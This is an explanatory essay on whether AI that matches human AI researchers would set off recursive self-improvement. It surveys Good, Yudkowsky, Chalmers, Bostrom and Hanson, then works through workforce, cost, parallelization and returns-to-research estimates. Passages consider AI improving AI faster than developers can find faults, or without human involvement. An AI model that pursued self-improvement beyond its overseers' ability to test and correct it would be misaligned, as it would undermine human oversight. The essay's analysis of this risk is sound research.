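# Human-level AI research ability as the trigger for recursive self-improvement

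## The claim and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. One view of the dangers of AI holds that the critical moment comes when machines become as good at AI research as human researchers. Human effort would then no longer limit progress. Years of progress might take only months, and developers might not find the faults in one generation of systems before the next replaced it. Other writers doubt that the moment would be so dramatic, since research takes computing power, experiments and time as well as intelligence.

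AI systems have human-level AI research ability when they can do all the work of AI research and development at least as well as human researchers, at no greater cost. Cost matters because a system that matched a good researcher but cost a hundred times the researcher's salary to run would not replace human researchers or change the pace of progress much.

The argument from this ability to runaway progress goes as follows:

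1. Designing AI systems is intellectual work.
2. AI systems come to do that work at least as well as people.
3. They use the ability to produce an improved AI system, which does the work better still.
4. The improved system produces a further improvement in the same way, and so on, so progress feeds on itself.

Each step seems modest, but step 3 assumes that whatever method brought AI to human level will keep working above it. The writers who developed the argument disagreed about where the loop starts, and the proposed starting point has changed considerably over sixty years.

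### From ultraintelligence to crossover

The idea of a threshold is older than the argument. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann, studying how a machine could reproduce itself, reasoned that an automaton must exceed some critical size to make anything more complex than itself. Below that size it can only make simpler things. Above it, each automaton can make a more complex one, and the process can become explosive. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a modern equivalent, introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own workings and pick out what to change. They find no evidence that today's language models have this ability in full. But their condition applies to a system that rewrites itself unaided. Human researchers improve AI models without being able to simulate their own brains,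 and an AI system doing research on a separate model could presumably improve it without simulating itself.

The argument in its familiar form comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The step to the first improved machine follows almost directly from the definition. Good left open what would happen if a machine only matched human machine designers.

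The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lowered the threshold to human equivalence in a 1996 article, which the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that AI systems running on those computers do the work. Two years after the systems reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. Because they then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite limit. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing both the estimate and the hardware extrapolation it was based on.

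By 2008 Yudkowsky had a different trigger, which made no reference to human ability. It was a system's ability to improve the thing that does the improving. He set out this view in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Scientific knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, he argued, but the human brain doing the science stays the same. A program that understood and rewrote its own design would have no such fixed part. He expected such a program either to stall or to take off. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed up its own code once and then has nothing more to gain. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few further revisions and then stalled. Above some threshold, each improvement would lead to more than one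 further improvement, much as a pile of uranium goes critical once it is large enough. Yudkowsky thought a system could avoid both outcomes only if its returns diminished at a suspiciously exact rate.

That dichotomy applies to a system that improves alone. When people and new chips keep contributing from outside, a weak feedback loop can speed up progress somewhat without dying out or exploding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI has long contained such loops.

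Yudkowsky also popularised the term recursive self-improvement, and others have since broadened its meaning. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, keeps his emphasis on a system improving its own ability to make improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy separates a weak form, which raises performance within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns, from a strong form, which raises the capacity to improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, lists uses that differ much more widely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for AI that improves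 itself without human involvement. Two people could therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun while agreeing on every fact about what AI systems are doing.

Chalmers did the most to set out what the argument needs. He split it into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (equivalence); soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (extension); and soon after that there will be AI far beyond any human (amplification). By "soon" he meant within decades.

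The extension premise supports step 3. It holds if people reach human-level AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying a brain into software is not extendible on its own either, because a more faithful copy is still a copy of the same brain. Machine learning does look extendible, because improving the learning algorithm or training for longer should produce a better system. Developers built today's AI systems with machine learning, which supports the premise.

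Amplification depends on the shakier premise that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and gave a simple example of how it could fail. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, each generation will be better than the last forever, but the total improvement will never exceed about 21 percent.

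Chalmers made two further points that bring the argument close to its present form. First, he saw that the argument works for any capacity, not just general intelligence, as long as having more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. His example was programming ability, and AI research ability is an even more obvious candidate. Second, he noted that the loop could start with a system well below human level if that system could produce better systems, although he thought humans were the only clear example of anything that could.

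In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how much of the work the system does, where Good had asked how able it is. Bostrom's critical point is the "crossover", after which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement and other people's work on it drives the smaller part. He placed it somewhere above human level. His model is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

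Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from people. After it, the effort grows with the system's own ability, and if resistance does not grow much, the rate of improvement rises.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback to matter, Google's products would have to do nearly all of its employees' work. The guide finds Bostrom's case for a quick passage from human level to crossover unpersuasive, with good reason. A promising AI project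 will attract more people and money, but that is far from supplying most of its own inputs.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate with the history of innovation. He observed that companies have always made tools that help them make better tools, and that these cycles of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed in the early 1970s after Engelbart lost most of his funding. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool takes a few key ideas and then "thousands of small insights", which build up across a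 large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because better software did not change the brains of the people writing it. When the two met for a live debate in 2011, their main disagreement was over what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky guessed that building a general AI would take about ten more deep insights, and certainly not a thousand. Hanson thought a mind was more like New York, which is powerful because of how much it contains. He argued that few people would move to a better-designed city laid out in the desert. In his view, a machine would have to get its vast stock of knowledge and routines from humanity somehow, however clever its architecture. He made a related point in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), where he called very lumpy technical advances rare.

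Hanson's view that content matters has held up well so far. Today's leading models are trained on an enormous stock of human writing in large data centers, and none came from a small team with a handful of insights. But his objection was to what he called a local scenario, in which one small team outgrows the rest of the world, and he granted even that some chance. He did not deny that AI could speed up AI research across an industry. If progress does consist of thousands of small contributions, very large numbers of AI workers might be good at supplying them, depending on what the work involves.

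### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values to improve the network's outputs.

Development begins when someone proposes a change, such as a new arrangement of the network, a better mix of training text or a different way of rewarding good answers. Engineers turn the proposal into code, then train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare them. Plenty of ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the team tests the promising ones on increasingly large models. The ideas that still work go into the final training run, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months and which no company can afford to repeat often. Staff then test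 what the model can do, where it fails and whether it is safe to release, and they use the failures to come up with new ideas.

Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity covers coming up with ideas, writing code and interpreting results. But experiments also take chips and calendar time, however intelligent the person or machine running them.

Developers use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used for the final training run, experimental compute for testing research ideas beforehand, and inference compute for running trained models. Inference compute serves both customers and the company's own research, since an AI researcher is a trained model. All three uses share the same hardware, so until a company buys more chips, running more AI researchers leaves less compute for the experiments they propose.

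Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues track it by how much training it takes to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. In practice, these gains create a feedback loop, because higher efficiency gives a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model helps researchers find the next gain.

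### Automation, acceleration and explosion

People often conflate three claims about this loop. *Full automation* of AI research means that AI systems do all of it. Human-level AI research ability makes this possible, but regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or computing power. An *intelligence explosion* is a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve that last term for capability going to infinity in finite time, and they criticize Good for inferring an explosion directly from a machine that can design machines.

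Progress can slow down even when AI systems do all the research. Suppose a company replaces all its researchers with AI systems of equal skill and cost. At first, it gets the same research for the same money. Suppose also that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research the AI systems can do, but that ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs three times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 18 and the third takes 27.

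The result reverses if each doubling needs 1.9 times as much research as the last. The second doubling then takes 11.4 months and the third 10.8, so progress accelerates with no outside help. But the tenth still takes about seven and a half months and ends eight years after the start, which is too gradual to call an explosion. At 1.5 times, the second doubling takes nine months and the tenth takes less than one. In economists' terms, progress speeds up rather than slows down only if a ratio called the returns to research effort exceeds 1.

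The example also assumes that the difficulty grows at a steady rate and that nothing runs short. A real loop could accelerate for a while and then run short of chips, data or human judgment, so acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration later, as Cunningham and colleagues stress.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI can contribute to AI research. The dispute is about whether parity with human researchers is a sharp turning point. Progress may accelerate at about the moment when AI systems can do the whole job. Or AI may take over the job piece by piece, while chips, experiments and training runs determine the pace both before and after parity, in which case a graph of progress wouldn't show when parity was reached.

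## Why matching human researchers could be enough

Good's argument required a machine that surpassed every human designer. The argument that matching a good AI researcher could be enough depends on companies being able to do things with software that they can't do with an employee. Otherwise, building such a machine would be like hiring one more researcher.

A developer can copy an AI that matches human researchers. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips used for training can afterwards run a great many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that number at probably hundreds of thousands for a frontier model of the time, each producing about ten words a second, and projected that it would reach many millions within a few years.

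The copies don't sleep, and they may think faster than people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) puts human thinking speed at around 380 words a minute, or about six a second. A copy that produces ten words a second around the clock gets through nearly five times as many words in a day as a person who thinks for eight hours, though a model's words may be worth less than an expert's.

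A company can also replace every copy as soon as it has a better model, whereas a new generation of human researchers takes decades to raise and educate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems do all AI research, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even at today's pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

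To show that a larger workforce would matter, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically, but it doesn't follow that ten times more researchers would speed it up by as much. A company that lost most of its staff would have to drop projects it considers important, whereas one that gained staff would add projects it had so far considered less important.

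### How many researchers could one company run?

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A hundred tokens come to roughly 75 English words. Each token takes a certain amount of computation, so the number of tokens a company can generate in a day measures how much work it can get out of its models. Chan and colleagues divide that number by the tokens that one researcher's working day corresponds to:

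10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researcher-equivalents

That is 20 million researchers, while a frontier company employs thousands.

The method comes from Denain, Ho and Sevilla, who estimated OpenAI's daily token count in two ways. The first estimate was based on hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, for running models, which is enough for around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software developers who pay for direct access brings the total to 20 trillion. Their combined median was 19 trillion, and Chan and colleagues use the order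 of magnitude, 10¹³.

The figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which Wijk and colleagues compared models with human experts. The models generated that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researcher-equivalents.

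This is the weaker of the two numbers. It is the amount the models wrote in up to eight hours, but the calculation requires the amount a model would have to write to accomplish what an expert does in eight hours. The two amounts are equal only if the model's run is as productive as the expert's day.

Under another of Epoch AI's conversions, a working day of human thought comes to 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the total to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the computing power of the chips by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. Even that is ten times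 the combined staff of all the frontier laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10,000 people.

The count uses all the computing power that OpenAI had for running models, nearly all of which was serving customers. If the company gave a tenth of that power to research, the count would fall to 2 million researcher-equivalents. But the figures date from 2025, and capacity has grown quickly since. The world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Neither correction matters much when the comparison is between millions of researcher-equivalents and thousands of human researchers.

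### What if expert-level AI is expensive to run?

Chan and colleagues openly assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If that is wrong, a much larger correction could be needed. Developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it think for longer, so the first systems to match experts may do so by using enormous amounts of computing power on each task. Forethought considers a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

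Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5's output, so a day of a researcher's work would cost $5 if it took 500,000 tokens.

| Running cost compared with today's systems | Researcher-equivalents | Cost of one researcher-day |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | $5 |
| 100 times higher | 200,000 | $500 |
| 1,000 times higher | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 times higher | 2,000 | $50,000 |

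Whether human-level AI triggers recursive self-improvement depends on its price as well as its ability. Epoch AI assumed that a software engineer is paid $50 to $100 an hour, or $400 to $800 for a working day. The running costs of AI could rise about a hundredfold before it became as expensive as the engineer, and the company could still run 200,000 researcher-equivalents. At 1,000 times today's cost, the company could run 20,000 at about $5,000 a day each, which it might pay for an exceptional researcher but not for an ordinary one. At 10,000 times, it could run only 2,000, no more than a laboratory's present staff, and people would be far cheaper.

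In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord found moderate evidence that the most advanced AI agents were becoming exponentially more expensive for each hour of human work they replace. Over seven years, models grew 4,000 times larger and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold, though big efficiency gains offset some of this. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year, and the cost of doing those tasks also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost rises faster than that, each new ability costs more per hour than the last.

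A reply on LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, compares AI and human costs on the longest tasks that each frontier model can complete with a 50% success rate. The ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen with successive models. When spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete still doubled about every three months. This is fairly strong evidence against a steady rise in running costs, but it comes from tasks that models can already do. Nobody knows what the hardest parts of research will cost when AI first manages them.

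A high price probably wouldn't last, either. Across five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, a system that was initially 1,000 times too expensive would reach today's running costs in about two years and eight months, and one that was 10,000 times too expensive would take about three years and seven months. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the annual decline that range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task. Part of the decline comes from cheaper hardware, so better software alone would take longer to cut costs this much. Still, if the first AI system that can do the whole job is too expensive to change the pace of progress right away, the delay seems likely to be a few years.

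### Which researchers does AI have to match?

Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software. The vast majority don't work on frontier models and aren't close to the limits of human ability. An AI system that matched the average member of this group would add to a supply that is already plentiful. Chan and colleagues write of millions of "top human researchers", which is a higher standard, but the token arithmetic that gives 20 million researcher-equivalents doesn't measure their quality.

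Many mediocre researchers may not add up to one exceptional one. Standard economic models of research add everyone's effort into a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible, and builds a model that avoids this implication.

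In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many different tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. More copies help with the tasks AI can do, but people still have to do the rest. Greater capability without greater efficiency is also a problem, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Progress can keep accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

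Tadepalli fitted the model to recent trends and ran it 200,000 times with different assumptions. Efficiency was a tighter constraint than capability in 80 percent of the runs, although the example of Radford and the students might suggest the opposite. The range of tasks AI can do seems to be widening quickly enough, and the supply of AI labor is more likely to fall short.

But this does not fully answer the objection, because the model measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

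The right idea may not take long to have, but it is hard to be the person who has it. Tadepalli also concedes that, in the model, a larger number of researchers can still make up for lower ability within a single task. If spotting a promising new approach counts as one task, enough students could still outdo Radford at it.

Chan and colleagues point out a second consequence of the objection. If many average researchers can't replace an exceptional one, then an AI system that improves from mediocre to exceptional adds much more to research than a headcount would suggest. Matching average researchers would then add less than the workforce estimate implies, and surpassing them would add more.

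A more useful standard is matching a whole laboratory. Forethought's standard is AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at the field's leading companies. Such systems would have to do routine engineering, judge what to try next as well as the best researchers do, and combine everyone's results. This is the most demanding standard and the closest to human-level AI research ability. It also largely avoids the problem of the exceptional researcher, because a leading laboratory's output already includes what its exceptional researchers contribute.

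### How many researchers can work at once?

Suppose AI systems meet that standard cheaply, and a laboratory goes from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones. Economists usually assume that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power, λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes λ to be ¾ for technology in general, which allows for some duplicated work. With 10,000 times as many researchers, the laboratory would then make progress 1,000 times faster (10,000^¾ = 1,000). A year of progress at the old pace would take about nine hours, at least until ideas became harder to find.

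Averaging estimates for AI research, Chan and colleagues put λ at 1.40. At that value, progress would be about 400,000 times faster, and a year's worth would take less than a minute and a half. They don't apply the number to a sudden jump like this, and they warn that researchers have tested these models only against growth of a few percent a year.

The economist Phil Trammell thinks the usual assumption is wrong for workforces of this size. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. Research is different, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*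 (2026), Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

Trammell therefore adds to the standard model a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. Existing tools and methods of organization set this ceiling, and any effort above it is wasted. Better tools raise the ceiling. One such tool is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

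The ceiling in AI research has two main causes. First, some steps in an experiment need the results of earlier steps, so extra chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a fast-growing AI workforce might do the most easily divided work first, leaving later researchers with work that is harder to divide.

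The pace of progress after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the AI workforce, the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology, Trammell still expects an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

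Trammell gives several good replies to this. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything existing copies know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of education. The switch from people to AI could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal in one step. AI systems could also become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and could improve their research taste (their judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing) much faster than people can. Unlike human employees, they presumably won't leave to start rival companies.

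A lack of diversity currently puts AI at a disadvantage, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. But neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so developers may eventually build AI teams more varied than human ones.

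*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a commentary on LessWrong, predicts that AI systems will in time share memories and complex internal states directly, which would mostly solve the coordination problem. Research would then be limited mainly by how long experiments take. A company could also use its computing power to run fewer copies at higher speed, which would shorten the thinking between experiments but not the experiments themselves.

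These replies make it likely that a laboratory could use far more AI researchers than it now has human ones, but they don't show that it could use 20 million. Trammell, who still thinks that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, says that hardly anyone has studied how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. A suitable problem would be to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. If results stopped improving beyond a few thousand agents, most of the 20 million would be redundant, and a laboratory would do better to use the computing power for experiments.

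## Full automation and diminishing returns

Suppose AI systems do all AI research and never have to wait for chips. Progress then keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

### The growth equation

Economists weigh these two effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

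dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure as algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is effective research labor, the number of researchers adjusted for how well and how fast they work.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

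The exponent β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a team of fixed size can improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, which means β is above 0 in those fields. It is probably above 0 in AI research too. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from their training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on.

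Human researchers have to be hired, but under full automation the research workforce grows as software improves. Chan and colleagues write this as E = kA, where E is the workforce, A is the level of software and k is a constant. If A measures how efficiently trained models run, the equation follows directly, because doubling that efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If A measures how efficiently developers train models, an increase in A gives them a more capable model from the same chips, rather than more models. E = kA then holds only if doubling training efficiency raises the workforce's productivity as much as doubling its size would. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

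Putting kA in place of E gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = cA^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

growth rate of A = cA^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, software improves at a constant percentage rate. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so progress accelerates if r exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. With a fixed staff, a 1 percent rise in A changes dA/dt by 1 − β percent. With an automated staff, the larger workforce adds another λ percent. The growth rate of A rises only if dA/dt rises by a larger percentage than A, so 1 − β + λ must exceed 1.

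Ideas getting harder to find therefore doesn't prove that automated research would slow down. It shows that β is above 0, but research would slow down only if β were also larger than λ. Computer chips, for example, have taken more and more research to improve, yet Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, estimated that r for computing hardware has historically been about 7. For graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, it was about 5 between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be somewhat too high, and they count spending on equipment as well as on people. Still, a field can have steeply diminishing returns and an r far above 1.

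### Acceleration and fizzle in numbers

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

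If instead λ = 0.7 and β = 1, then r = 0.7. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81, so each doubling takes about 23 percent longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
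| Ninth | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 107 months |

In the accelerating case, nine doublings take 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times faster than before. In the other case, the same doublings take almost nine years.

Nine doublings make software 512 times more efficient. That is a large gain from a fixed stock of chips, but smaller than the 700-fold gain that developers made between 2019 and 2026 by the GPT-2 measure. In the example, the doubling times then keep shrinking, and software quality becomes infinite less than two months after the ninth doubling. That is impossible, so r has to fall at some point before then.

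The example also assumes that progress starts at today's pace and doesn't jump when millions of AI researchers take over from a few thousand people. Every doubling time in the table is proportional to the first, so if automation immediately made progress five times faster, nine doublings would take about three and a half months in the accelerating case and about 21 months in the other. A large enough initial jump could therefore look like an explosion for a while even with r below 1.

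### How Ho and Whitfill estimated r

No one has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from research done by people. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown in each of three fields, computer vision (the analysis of images), reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models.

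Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the papers published in each field, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors.) They measured improvement using earlier estimates of how quickly each field's algorithms had become more efficient. These estimates gave only an average rate for each field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software had improved steadily.

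That assumption makes r easy to calculate. If A grows at a constant rate, E^λ / A^β has to stay constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. It follows that:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

The central estimate for language models was 1.89, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning it was between 1.2 and 1.9, with a wider interval than computer vision's, from 0.38 to 2.71. All three central estimates suggest acceleration, but only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

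The λ of 1.40 in the worked example is the average across the three fields, and it is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and Tadepalli's model has the same limit. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to limited data. A single average growth rate can't separate λ from β, since any pair with the same ratio fits it equally well. They hope the ratio is still about right.

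Even if it is, the 17 months could be badly wrong. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If both numbers are halved, to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, r is still 1.39, but each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last, and progress needs about 32 months to become ten times faster. It also needs 17 doublings, which would make software about 130,000 times more efficient. Physical limits are much more likely to prevent a gain that large than a gain of a few hundredfold. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are thus better evidence that progress would accelerate than of how soon or by how much.

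### Eth and Davidson's case

In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. They drew on estimates of r for several fields by the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, the estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

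Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year. The number of people working on algorithms is harder to measure, but US employment in programming grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold. These figures suggest growth of around 7 percent a year, which makes r about 4. Eth and Davidson rightly advise being especially cautious about this number, because most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the number of people who do could have grown at quite a different rate.

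Most of these estimates cover only part of what makes AI better. Developers also improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training methods. Eth and Davidson think counting these later gains might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

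These adjustments go in a reasonable direction, but their size is a matter of judgment. Adding the gains from fine-tuning is fair only if the count of researchers includes the people who did the fine-tuning. If that group grew faster than the rest of the field, r would rise by less.

The range of 1 to 4 comes from years when developers' computing power was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where computing power stops growing. They still consider a software-driven explosion "at least decently likely", but their range now includes values at which it would fizzle out.

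A fizzle wouldn't necessarily be slow. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that full automation could shorten this to a month or two. With a first doubling of one month and an r of 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year, which they think is roughly as fast as the most capable AI systems improve today with the help of new chips. (Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last here, and not 23 percent as in the table, because Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work. That amounts to setting λ at 1 and β at 1.43.)

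### How fast and how far?

An r above 1 isn't enough to determine how large an explosion would be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the size by combining three uncertain quantities: how much faster progress becomes as soon as AI takes over the research, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They gave a probability of about 60 percent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten.

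Three years of progress in one year would be a serious problem for anyone trying to test or regulate AI systems, but it is far less than the limitless growth in the equation.

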